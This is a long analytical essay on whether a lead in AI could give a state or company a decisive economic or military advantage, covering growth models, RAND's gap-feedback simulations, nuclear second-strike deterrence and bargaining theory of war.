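The essay estimates that four years after this feedback begins, the first mover would have about 80 times the panel area it started with. A rival that noticed only then would have to invest $40 billion to match an original investment of $500 million. That would not deter a major power, since $40 billion is about a third of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter. The time needed to manufacture and launch so many panels is a more serious obstacle. A swarm closer to the Sun could also shade a rival's panels.

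These timings are mostly the essayist's own guesses. One reader pointed out that anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could presumably build it on Earth too, and would already be racing to do so, which makes a year's head start unlikely. Davidson, commenting on the essay, suspected that Earth has so much room for growth that one country could become dominant before space mattered.

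Access to space may be less evenly divided than output, however. In a discussion published by Forethought, Avi Parrack and Davidson considered whether SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could use this to keep rivals out of space. If it did, its claim on space would depend much more on controlling access than on its 25% share of world output.

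### Whether one company could do it

Davidson also asked whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else, then extend that monopoly by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable regulation or sabotaging its rivals. AI would by then do far more mental work than people, so the company would control nearly all the world's mental labour.

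Mental labour still needs factories, machines and robots to act on the physical world. The company would have to own more of these than everyone else combined before its monopoly ended. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual output. He generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine more months before a rival catches up. If that capital can build a copy of itself every month, it will double nine times and reach $512 trillion.

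The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. The table leaves out growth in the rest of the world's capital, which would make the task harder.

| Capital doubles every | Company's capital after 9 months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 9 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 12 months | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

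Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year just after AI reached human level, so he thought the company would probably not succeed. He later decided that the relevant AI was the much more capable AI that would follow a software intelligence explosion, which made the scenario more plausible to him. The scenario's other assumptions are hard to meet. Anthropic's cash, investments and credit at the end of September came to about a seventh of the $1 trillion, and no American developer now has a public lead close to nine months. The government would also have strong reasons to intervene. But a company can coordinate much better than a country, so it could refuse every trade that helped its rivals.

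In an exchange about Davidson's essay, Kokotajlo said he thought Davidson was too cautious. He argued that China or perhaps even Israel could outgrow the rest of the world if it began a fast intelligence explosion six months before anyone else and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He thought a company might also manage this alone. It would sell software, drugs and other products, and spend the money on raw materials and labour to build robot factories, until those factories could expand without outside help.

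Much of their disagreement was about copying. Kokotajlo again expected human copying to stay at its old pace, so that by the time engineers elsewhere had learned to make one of the leader's products, it would be obsolete. Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as much as inventing, since the copier has the finished product as a clue. Kokotajlo replied that this would be true only if the copiers had equally good AI, and theirs would be six months behind. Davidson accepted that during an explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and that copying could then be too slow.

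Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about whether the leader could build factories fast enough to keep its lead. Davidson pointed out that software improvements must eventually slow, after which followers would have AI nearly as good as the leader's. If building a robot economy took many more years, the followers could catch up. Kokotajlo expected the leader to have more than half of the world's useful physical capital by then. Davidson thought it hard to know whether capital could double in under three months so soon after the explosion. He also expected established companies such as ASML to demand a large share of the gains in return for their help, which would make it harder for the leader to outgrow everyone else.

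Kokotajlo conceded that if Israel had 5% of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, the United States would probably catch up quickly. So the smaller the leader, the more the argument depends on the leader using its better software to build factories before anyone with more chips can copy the software.

### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

Davidson's curve has one number for each economy, so it cannot separate a lead in AI from a lead in using it. Sytsma's RAND model, published in February 2026, has a separate variable for each. It assumes that AI can do any work people can, and it links the gaps between a leading and a following bloc in technology (X), deployment (D), hardware (H) and income per person (G). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader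 has twice as much and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

The gaps change according to three equations:

rate of change of X = φ + λX·X + β·min(D, H)

rate of change of D = ξ + ρ·X + λD·D − τ·max(D − H, 0)

rate of change of H = ψ + μ·G + λH·H.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λX | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λD | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
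| λH | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI helps to improve it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head start in each gap | 0 to 1 |

In the first equation, a negative λX means the follower copies faster than the leader can use its technology to improve further. At −0.14, the technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. A positive λX means better AI helps the leader improve AI faster than copying erodes the lead. The last term adds what the leader learns from running AI at scale, which depends on how much AI its hardware can run. In the second equation, better technology encourages wider use, but a shortage of hardware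 limits that use. In the third, a richer leader can build more hardware.

If investment responds quickly to opportunities, the income gap is X + D, or X + H when hardware limits deployment. If investment responds slowly, the same lead in AI takes longer to show up in income.

A positive λX is enough to make the gaps widen, because the links between the gaps can only reinforce one another. Widening is also possible when λX is negative. If hardware is plentiful, it happens when

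β·ρ > λX·λD.

Deployment then improves the technology, and better technology increases deployment, faster than copying and saturation reduce the two gaps. For example, if λX is −0.14 and λD is −0.20, their product is 0.028. If β and ρ are both 0.2, their product is 0.04, which is large enough for the gaps to grow, even though each would shrink on its own.

When hardware limits deployment and investment is quick, the gaps widen if

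β·μ > λX·(λH + μ).

Here the leader spends its extra income on data centres, runs more AI in them, learns from running it and earns still more. If λX is −0.14, λH is −0.20 and μ is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.021, so β must be above 0.42. A hardware shortage can therefore protect a leader as well as slow it down. Sytsma also finds that, when hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the widening of the income gap but does not prevent it.

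### What the simulations found

The real values of most of these parameters are unknown, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges above and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. In each run, outside factors widened the leader's gaps for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. The length of this head start is how long the gaps were widening, not how far ahead the leader was in time. At the top of the range, a 24-month head start would leave the leader's technology about seven times as good as the follower's.

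| Head start | Gaps eventually close (quick investment) | 100-fold income gap (quick investment) | 100-fold income gap (slow investment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Each percentage comes from about 500 runs, so differences of two or three points could be chance. Whether the gaps close depends on the feedbacks. The length of the head start has no clear effect on that and mainly changes how far apart the two blocs are after 20 years.

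A 100-fold gap in output per person is extreme. If the two blocs had equal populations, the leader would produce 99% of their combined output, and if the follower had four times as many people, the leader would still produce 96%. To open that gap in 20 years from equality, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. With equal populations, a leader that then spent a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire output.

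In the remaining runs, the gaps widen but stay below this threshold, and on average the leader's income is about 30% higher after 20 years. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive economic advantages too, because the lead grows by itself. But 30% would be a modest advantage in bargaining. American income per person is already nearly three times China's in the figures Davidson uses.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942, or 96%, had a positive λX. Of the rest, 80 reached it through spending income on hardware and two through the feedback between deployment and technology alone. Two is surprisingly few, because the condition for that feedback is easy to meet within these ranges. The typical product of β and ρ is 0.25, several times the typical product of λX and λD when λX is negative. Hardware usually stops the feedback, since deployment soon outgrows the available chips and the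 leader then has to buy more. According to Sytsma's summary of the study, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with a positive λX and 14.5 years without.

The follower may be able to keep the gap from growing so large. Sytsma simulated a policy called full-stack denial, in which the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware once the leader's income is five times the follower's. The strongest version prevented 92.8% of the 100-fold gaps that had arisen without a positive λX, but only 11.5% of those that had arisen with one. A milder policy, which limited how widely other countries adopted the leader's AI, prevented at most 19.3% and 0.8%, respectively. Acting earlier helped, and strong full-stack denial that began early prevented about a quarter of the gaps with a positive λX.

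It is not obvious how a follower could do this in practice. Currently it is the leader that restricts chips. A follower would need something the leader could not quickly replace, such as minerals or chipmaking machines, and would have to use it before its own income fell far behind the leader's.

### How much the results depend on the assumptions

These percentages are shares of random draws, not probabilities of real-world outcomes. Sytsma drew λX uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in 62.5% of draws, and gaps widen in all of those by construction. Gaps widened in about 80% of all runs, which means they widened in slightly under half of the 37.5% with a negative λX. The share among negative draws is more informative about the model than the overall 80%.

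The same point applies to the 100-fold gaps. About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws should have had a positive λX, and 1,942 of those (78%) reached the threshold. Of the roughly 1,500 others, 82 (5.5%) did. If these two rates stayed the same, the overall result would change as follows.

| Draws with a positive λX | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 62.5% (as in the study) | 51% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 5% | 9% |
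| None | 5.5% |

Somebody who thinks self-reinforcing technology unlikely should therefore expect a 100-fold gap much less often than the study's headline figures suggest.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also hard to justify when the lead is large. Sytsma started from estimates that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months and that automated research might make this about four times as fast, and then assumed that half of software progress matters for the economy and a quarter of the speed-up lasts after copying. This gives about 0.53, rounded down to 0.50. The result is a fixed amount added to the logarithmic gap each year, but the model multiplies λX by the gap itself, so a larger gap grows faster. The two agree only when the leader is about 2.7 times as good as the follower, and beyond that the model's gap grows faster than the calculation supports.

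The value of λX makes a great difference over 20 years. With λX at 0.50 and no other feedback, a 10% lead in technology becomes a 100-fold lead in about eight years. At 0.25 it takes more than 15 years, and at 0.10 nearly 40. The model keeps every parameter constant, but Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap might stop growing at some very large size.

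The denial result also depends on how strong the policy is assumed to be. Strong denial lowers λX by 0.06. Positive values of λX range up to 0.50, so only 12% of the positive draws are close enough to zero for denial to make them negative. This is about the share of 100-fold gaps that the policy prevented. If the follower could slow the leader's research more, denial would probably prevent more of these gaps.

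The model leaves out trade in goods and services, alliances and third countries. Davidson required a majority of world output because of trade, but a model with two separate blocs cannot represent the German factories and Dutch machines that could capture part of a leader's gains. The results therefore show what could happen if the leader needed little from anyone else, and do not independently confirm Davidson's argument.

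Both arguments depend on whether a lead in technology compounds faster than followers can copy the technology, and there is only a little evidence on this so far. If the American lead over China has stayed near its seven-month average while AI improved at a steady pace, the forces widening the gap and those closing it have roughly balanced.

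## Whether a lead gives military leverage

Force could give a leader a larger share much sooner than economic growth could. Better weapons would be most useful against countries that cannot hit back. China and Russia can hit back, because a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A decisive strategic advantage would therefore require a way to deal with a rival's nuclear weapons.

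### What the leader would have to achieve

Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, both of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed with Luisa Rodriguez how AI might remove it. A state with a lead in AI could destroy all of a rival's weapons at once (a "splendid first strike"), cut the links between the rival's leaders and their forces, or build defences that stop the retaliating missiles.

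None of these has to work perfectly. The leader only needs the harm it expects from retaliation to be less than it is willing to accept. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) writes this as a condition. Let p be the probability that a first strike completely disarms the rival, V what the leader gains if it does, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attack itself. Striking is better than doing nothing if

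pV − (1 − p)D − I > 0.

If the leader would lose ten times as much from retaliation as it hoped to gain, and nothing from the attack itself, p would have to be above 91%. If it would lose a hundred times as much from retaliation, p would have to be above 99%.

Missile defence can make up for a first strike that leaves some warheads intact. China has about 600 warheads, according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay on AI and deterrence. If all of them were ready to launch, the average number reaching their targets would be as follows.

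| Share destroyed by the first strike | Share of the rest intercepted | Warheads that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 30 |
| 95% | 90% | 3 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.6 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 |

Even the second row could mean the loss of three cities.

Leaders also differ in how much harm they would accept. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that an option gives an actor no decisive advantage if the actor would never use it, so the same weapon could be decisive for a dictator and useless to a democracy. In a discussion of *Second Strike*, its author suggested that actors who care less about immediate losses need a smaller technological lead. He or she also worried that automation would make governments more willing to risk their own civilians, whose labor the economy would no longer need.

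### The case that a lead would be enough

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from the Gulf War. In 1991 Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to prepare its defences. Attackers normally need three to five times as many troops, tanks and guns as defenders, but the American-led coalition had roughly the same number or fewer. It won the ground war in 100 hours. Situational Awareness puts the coalition's losses at 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraq's at 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition had better sensors, guided weapons, tank sights and aircraft, but nothing that Iraqi engineers couldn't have understood.

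Superintelligence could open such a gap quickly. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade, while robots mass-produce the results. The leader could then find submarines and mobile missile launchers, sabotage them with tiny drones and build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. It might not need to do all of this. If an intelligence explosion were fast enough, a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI, and Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might disable a less advanced military by hacking it before the leader had deployed superintelligence widely.

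Aschenbrenner's argument is much stronger for conventional war than for nuclear war. Iraq, his example, had no nuclear weapons. Destroying 99% of an army is enough to win a battle, but a nuclear arsenal could still have several warheads left after losing the same share.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI might close this gap by making it cheaper to disarm a rival. Pimpale thinks deterrence has lasted because disarming a rival was too expensive, not because it was physically impossible. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles wins an arms race. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the rival had no comparable AI, the side building interceptors would win. The side with better AI could also afford large fleets of radar satellites to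 look for submarines and launchers. More accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads, which could reduce deaths in a first strike from millions to tens of thousands. Pimpale thinks this would make political leaders less reluctant to launch one.

This illustration requires a hundredfold fall in the price of interceptors. Pimpale predicts only a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware by the mid-2030s, which would make an interceptor cost the same as a missile. His evidence from company accounts supports a smaller fall. At two American rocket companies, research and administration made up about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still have a third to half of their current costs. A tenfold fall would also require much cheaper parts and manufacturing. Pimpale argues that parts would become cheaper because much of their price pays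 for design and testing. For example, one navigation device for satellites can cost over $100,000, while its components may cost a few thousand.

### Why retaliation is hard to rule out

In a chapter of a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues in detail that a lead is unlikely to give a decisive advantage. A splendid first strike, one that destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons, would require thousands of steps to go right at once, and the attacker could never rehearse it against the real target. If the leader had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of a rival's 100 mobile launchers, it would destroy all of them only 37% of the time.

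Submarines are harder to find than launchers. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and sound travels through it in complicated ways. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. Winter-Levy pointed out in the 80,000 Hours transcript that each can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could make the strike a disaster.

AI might still greatly improve the odds on each target, but the leader would have to know how good those odds were. Suppose its AI systems calculated a 99% chance of success, but there was a 10% chance that the rival had fooled them with decoys, in which case the strike would fail. The overall chance would be 89%, below the 91% threshold, even though the AI calculated correctly. Alignment would not remove this difficulty, because an AI that honestly does what its operator wants can still lack information that the rival is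 hiding. Fearon cites the analyst Edward Geist, who goes further and argues that combining the necessary sensor data may be too hard for any computer.

The rival would also respond, often with simple measures. It could build decoys, hide launchers under netting, move them more often or add warheads. Fearon points out that the rival can make such choices at random, and even a superintelligence could not predict them without access to the result. A rival facing very good missile defences could also deliver weapons in other ways. Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

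At any given moment, most interceptors based in orbit are on the wrong side of the Earth. The *Second Strike* essay estimates that the United States would therefore need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, and many times more for a modern missile that climbs faster. At Pimpale's hoped-for price of $100,000 each, 1,600 interceptors would cost $160 million. He imagines a system with tens of thousands of interceptors. Fifty thousand would stop about 30 missiles like the Hwasong-18 launched together from one area. That might be enough after a first strike that destroyed 95% of China's arsenal, but probably not if the surviving missiles climbed faster.

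Cyberattacks seem more promising, because software does not have to be manufactured. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) considers cyberattacks the most plausible area for AI to significantly outperform people. But states can keep their most important systems disconnected from outside networks, and Fearon notes that disabling communications would work only temporarily. The leader would have to destroy the weapons before the rival restored contact. Some states also have systems designed to retaliate even if their command networks fail, according to the interview summary *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*.

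Fearon sets aside the possibility that an AI could reliably control the minds of a rival's generals or leaders, which would make these precautions useless. He finds this fanciful, and a rival with its own AI advisers would probably be harder to manipulate. But his conclusion is firmer than the evidence allows. He shows that every method now imaginable has a plausible countermeasure, but a superintelligence might find a method that nobody has imagined. He does show that the leader would need great confidence in such a method before first using it.

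### Turning designs into weapons

A lead in AI begins as a lead in ideas, and Fearon expects delays in turning it into military power while a state builds factories, produces weapons, trains its forces and settles thousands of small disputes about how to use them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and that progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. In a long war, the leader would also have to replace its losses. Weisiger thinks the rate of resupply would limit even an army run by superhuman AI, because any system that gave it a large advantage would immediately become the enemy's main target.

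The Trump administration estimated that its planned missile shield, Golden Dome, would take three years to build, and the *Second Strike* essay considers this generous. Suppose a leader's AI designs a similar system and the follower's AI reaches the same level six months later, when construction is a sixth complete. To finish before the follower caught up, the leader would have to build six times as fast. The follower would need only enough extra or better-hidden warheads to make the leader doubt that the shield would work, not a shield of its own.

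A fast takeoff gives the leader a much larger advantage in designs but less time to build them, unless factories speed up too. If robot factories can double every month, as in the scenario where a company buys $1 trillion of capital, the leader's capacity would grow 64-fold in six months. Whether a lead of a few months could decide a nuclear contest therefore depends more on the speed of robotics and construction than on the speed of AI research.

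Some gains need little new hardware, though. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. Winter-Levy suggested that better AI could search this material for missile launchers without the rival knowing that anything had changed. A rival would see thousands of new satellites or interceptors and have time to prepare. He thought it mattered most whether AI progress becomes a military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. If it does, those states are vulnerable for a time. Something like this happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the United States was at times rather good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Even then, it would also have had to find the rest of the Soviet arsenal.

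Military leverage also depends on the size of the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that advanced AI could be decisive against a rival with today's AI and still give little advantage over one only slightly behind. In their example, the leader might need to be at level 30 while the follower was at level 15, and a lead of one level might never be enough, even at the very top. If each doubling of capability counts as one level, a six-month lead reaches 15 levels only when capability doubles every 12 days. The 15-level gap is only illustrative, but a small lead in a slow takeoff would fall short of any similar requirement.

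### What past leads bought

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. This four-year monopoly is the closest historical case to sole possession of a decisive weapon, and the United States gained very little from it. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. It tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The United States supplied the city by air instead of forcing its way through. The monopoly may have discouraged the Soviet Union from going further, for example by attacking the aircraft, but no one can know what it would otherwise have done.

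This is partly because the advantage was smaller than it sounds. As late as 1948 the United States had fewer than 100 bombs and only slow bombers to carry them. It had the bomb design years before it had an arsenal that could reliably defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union.

American leaders also did not want to use their nuclear arsenal. Winter-Levy explained that they doubted the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and did not want another war or to be seen as the aggressor. Some senior officers argued for preventive war in the late 1940s and early 1950s, but Pimpale writes that the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower, who took office after the monopoly had ended, objected that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

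An AI lead could differ from the nuclear monopoly on both counts. Developers can copy software immediately, so the leader would not need years to build up large numbers of AIs, although it would still have to wait for weapons. If AI made it possible to disarm a rival with few deaths, Eisenhower's objection would be much weaker. The monopoly is therefore good evidence that a technological lead does not automatically make rivals obey, but weaker evidence about a leader that could win with few deaths.

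*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examined 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force if it refused. Threats by states with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with about 32% for states without them. The study found no nuclear advantage after adding statistical controls. Sechser and Fuhrmann concluded that nuclear weapons help a state defend what it has but do little to help it take something from others, because carrying out the threat would badly damage its own interests and rarely help it get what it wants.

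In the same year, Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* reached what seems to be the opposite conclusion. Kroenig studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the side with more warheads achieved its basic goals 54% of the time, compared with 15% for the side with fewer. Kroenig's explanation is that the side with more warheads would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it is willing to run a greater risk of one.

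The two results conflict less than they appear to. Sechser and Fuhrmann mostly compared states that had nuclear weapons with states that did not, and counted only demands for change. Kroenig compared larger arsenals with smaller ones, and a state could succeed in his data simply by keeping what it already had. His sample is also small, with 52 observations covering only 26 pairs of states, each counted once from each side. Many of the pairs include the United States, which had advantages besides its warheads. Neither study offers much evidence about a state that could prevent retaliation almost completely, because hardly any such states have existed. At most, Kroenig's result suggests that a leader might gain something from reducing the damage it would suffer, long before it could prevent all of it.

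### Winning a war and winning a negotiation

To use a military advantage in bargaining, the leader must persuade the follower that the leader would rather fight than accept the current offer. This was Muthoo's point about outside options. Suppose there is 100 to divide and the follower is offering the leader 50. A successful first strike would give the leader all 100, but a failed one would bring retaliation and a loss of 1,000. If p is the probability of success, striking is worth 100p − 1,000(1 − p), ignoring the cost of the attack itself. The leader would therefore prefer to strike only if it were more than about 95% confident of success.

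| Chance that the strike succeeds | Value of striking | What the follower must offer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −10 | 50 |
| 95% | 45 | 50 |
| 97% | 67 | 67 |
| 99% | 89 | 89 |

The leader's ability to strike changes nothing until the weapon is about 95% reliable, after which it quickly becomes worth almost everything at stake. If the leader would lose only 100 from retaliation, the threat would start to matter at 75%. A ruler who cares little about civilian losses could therefore extract concessions with a much less reliable weapon than a democracy would need.

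The follower also has to believe the leader's figure for p. That will be difficult. AI cannot be counted as easily as planes and missiles, so different sides are likely to judge the balance of power differently (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The leader could demonstrate its method to convince the follower, but the method may then stop working. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which still work after a rival learns of them, from covert ones, which do not. A vast missile shield is public, so the leader could use it as a threat, but it takes years to build, which gives the follower time to respond. Knowledge of a hidden flaw in the follower's command network is covert. It could help to win a war, but the follower will repair the flaw as soon as the leader mentions it in a negotiation.

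Takeoff speed therefore affects the two uses differently. A fast takeoff is more likely to produce a brief covert advantage, which is useful mainly for a surprise attack. A slow takeoff gives the follower more time to respond, but if the leader can build a public advantage faster than the follower can counter it, the advantage would last long enough to bargain with. Pimpale thinks a superpower that did this could reshape the balance of power without using its nuclear weapons. Such an advantage could also lead the follower to attack first out of fear or to demand guarantees. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers ways a leader might reassure others, such as writing respect for their sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow.

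Without such an advantage, nuclear states bargain differently. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but the United States has been unable to make it give up its nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and Winter-Levy said that this gives the United States only limited influence over issues that matter enough to Russia.

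A leader would do better on matters the follower does not consider worth a nuclear risk, and against countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that early users of AI on the battlefield might seize territory of marginal importance, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. But he expects AI to favour defenders overall, because attackers must cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire. Winning battles may not bring political control either. The United States had overwhelming technological superiority in Vietnam and Afghanistan but failed to impose the governments it wanted.

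The leader could also make a series of small demands, none worth a nuclear war, while using deniable attacks to slow the follower's economy. *Second Strike* describes this as a serious danger to nuclear states without a strong AI industry, but notes that the leader would have to guess the follower's limit and could start the war it was trying to avoid if it guessed wrong. The essay predicts that China will be able to use the time its weapons give it, because it can develop its own AI and protect its arsenal with it. Russia has a much larger arsenal but little ability to compete in AI. Its weapons might deter an attack for decades while its share of the world economy shrank, and with it most of its other bargaining power.

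## Why a fast shift in power can make a deal impossible

War destroys things that both sides could have kept. Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1, the stronger state would win a war with probability 0.7, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. The stronger state can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war, and the other can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Any division that gives the stronger state between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both better off than fighting, so rational governments should be able to agree on one. Wars happen anyway, which Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called the central puzzle about war.

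Fearon pointed out that the lack of a world government, a common explanation for war, shows why states can fight but not why they would choose to when a deal would do both sides less damage. He thought that only two explanations really worked. States may misjudge each other, because each knows more about its own strength and resolve than it has reason to reveal. Or they may judge each other correctly and still face a commitment problem, because one of them is getting stronger and nothing will make it keep its promises later.

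In the second case, the declining side may attack while it still can, even if it never expects the rising side to attack. Fearon stressed that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia after invading Kuwait in 1990, it would not then have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to demand a great deal without fighting. With AI, a leader whose advantage is about to grow would be the rising side, and the follower would be the declining one.

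### A two-period example

Suppose the prize is worth 1 this year and 1 next year, and a war would give the winner both. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, once. The declining side would win with probability 0.7 this year and with a lower probability, q, next year.

If the declining side fights now, it can expect 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3. The rising side can expect 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5.

To prevent this, the rising side can offer at most the whole of this year's prize, which is 1. Next year it could fight and expect (1 − q) − 0.1, so it will not accept less than that. This leaves at most q + 0.1 for the declining side, which can therefore get no more than 1 + q + 0.1 from peace. Peace is possible only if

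1 + q + 0.1 ≥ 1.3, so q ≥ 0.2.

If q is 0.1, the declining side gets at most 1.2 from peace and prefers to fight, even though neither side has lied or made a mistake. Both sides would be better off if the declining side received 1.4 over the two years, but that would require 0.4 next year, when the rising side will be strong enough to refuse to give up more than 0.2.

The 0.2 threshold is also on the high side, because it assumes that the declining side gets everything the two sides save by not fighting next year. In Fearon's model the rising side makes the demands and keeps that saving, so a smaller shift in power can rule out a deal.

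| Who keeps the saving next year | Declining side's share next year | Lowest q that allows peace |
|---|---|---|
| The declining side | q + 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Both equally | q | 0.3 |
| The rising side | q − 0.1 | 0.4 |

*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) shows more generally that conflict is unavoidable if the amount one side can secure for itself is about to rise by more than the bargaining surplus. Here the surplus is 2 − 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.2. The rising side can secure 0.5 by fighting now and 0.9 − q by waiting a year, a rise of 0.4 − q. This exceeds the surplus whenever q is below 0.2, the same threshold as before.

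Powell showed that the same mechanism explains conflicts within states. In one model, a rich elite that has lost power launches a coup during an economic crisis. The poor majority would promise low taxes to prevent it, but once the economy recovers and the threat of a coup passes, the majority will have no reason to keep taxes low. In another model, rebels fight a government that is briefly weak. In both cases, the threatened side cannot concede enough at once to prevent the conflict. It has to spread its concessions over time, and it will soon be strong enough to stop making them.

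### Slower shifts

Spreading the same loss of power over a longer time can make a deal possible again. Suppose the prize now lasts four years and the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.25. For that side, fighting in the first year is worth 4 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 2.7.

| Chance of winning in each year | Most it can get from peace | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.85 | No |
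| 0.7, 0.475, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.525 | No |
| 0.7, 0.55, 0.4, 0.25 | 2.75 | Yes |

In the last row, the declining side would still have a 55% chance of winning a fight in the second year, so the rising side has to keep treating it well. The two sides also divide more of the prize there while the declining side is strong. In the first row, three-quarters of the prize is still undivided when the declining side has lost its strength.

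Relatively slow shifts can also cause war if they persist, though the war may come only after some delay, as Krainin (2015) proved in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*. Suppose there are 20 years at stake, and the declining side's chance of winning starts at 70% and falls by 2.5 percentage points a year. Fighting now is worth 20 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 13.9. Looking one year ahead, peace could be worth up to 1 + 19 × 0.675 + 0.1 = 13.925, slightly more than fighting. Looking two years ahead, it could be worth at most 2 + 18 × 0.65 + 0.1 = 13.8, which is less than fighting. Each year's decline would be tolerable if it were the last, but the rising side can hand over at most one year's prize at a time, and the declining side's losses build up faster than that.

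The length of time for which the winner keeps the prize therefore matters a great deal. In Fearon's model the two sides bargain for ever, and a war decides the division for good. If the rising side's chance of winning goes from p₁ to p₂ after one period, the declining side attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where c is its cost of fighting and δ is how much it values the next period compared with this one. Suppose δ is 0.9 and a war would cost the declining side one whole period's prize. It would then attack if its chance of winning were about to fall from 0.7 to below about 0.66. A fall of five percentage points is enough, because the loss lasts for ever and the cost of fighting does not.

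### When the prize is growing

These examples keep the prize the same size, whereas a takeoff would make it much larger. In the two-year example, let next year's prize be G times as large as this year's. Fighting now is worth 0.7(1 + G) − 0.1, and peace is worth at most 1 + qG + 0.1, so peace requires

q ≥ 0.7 − 0.5/G.

| Next year's prize, compared with this year's | Lowest q that allows peace |
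|---|---|
| The same | 0.20 |
| 2 times | 0.45 |
| 10 times | 0.65 |
| 100 times | 0.695 |

If the prize grows tenfold, the declining side will fight rather than let its chance of winning fall from 70% to 60%. The rising side cannot offer enough to compensate for that loss, because everything that exists today is worth little compared with a share of the future prize. The result is only slightly milder if the cost of fighting next year also rises tenfold, in which case q must be at least 0.56.

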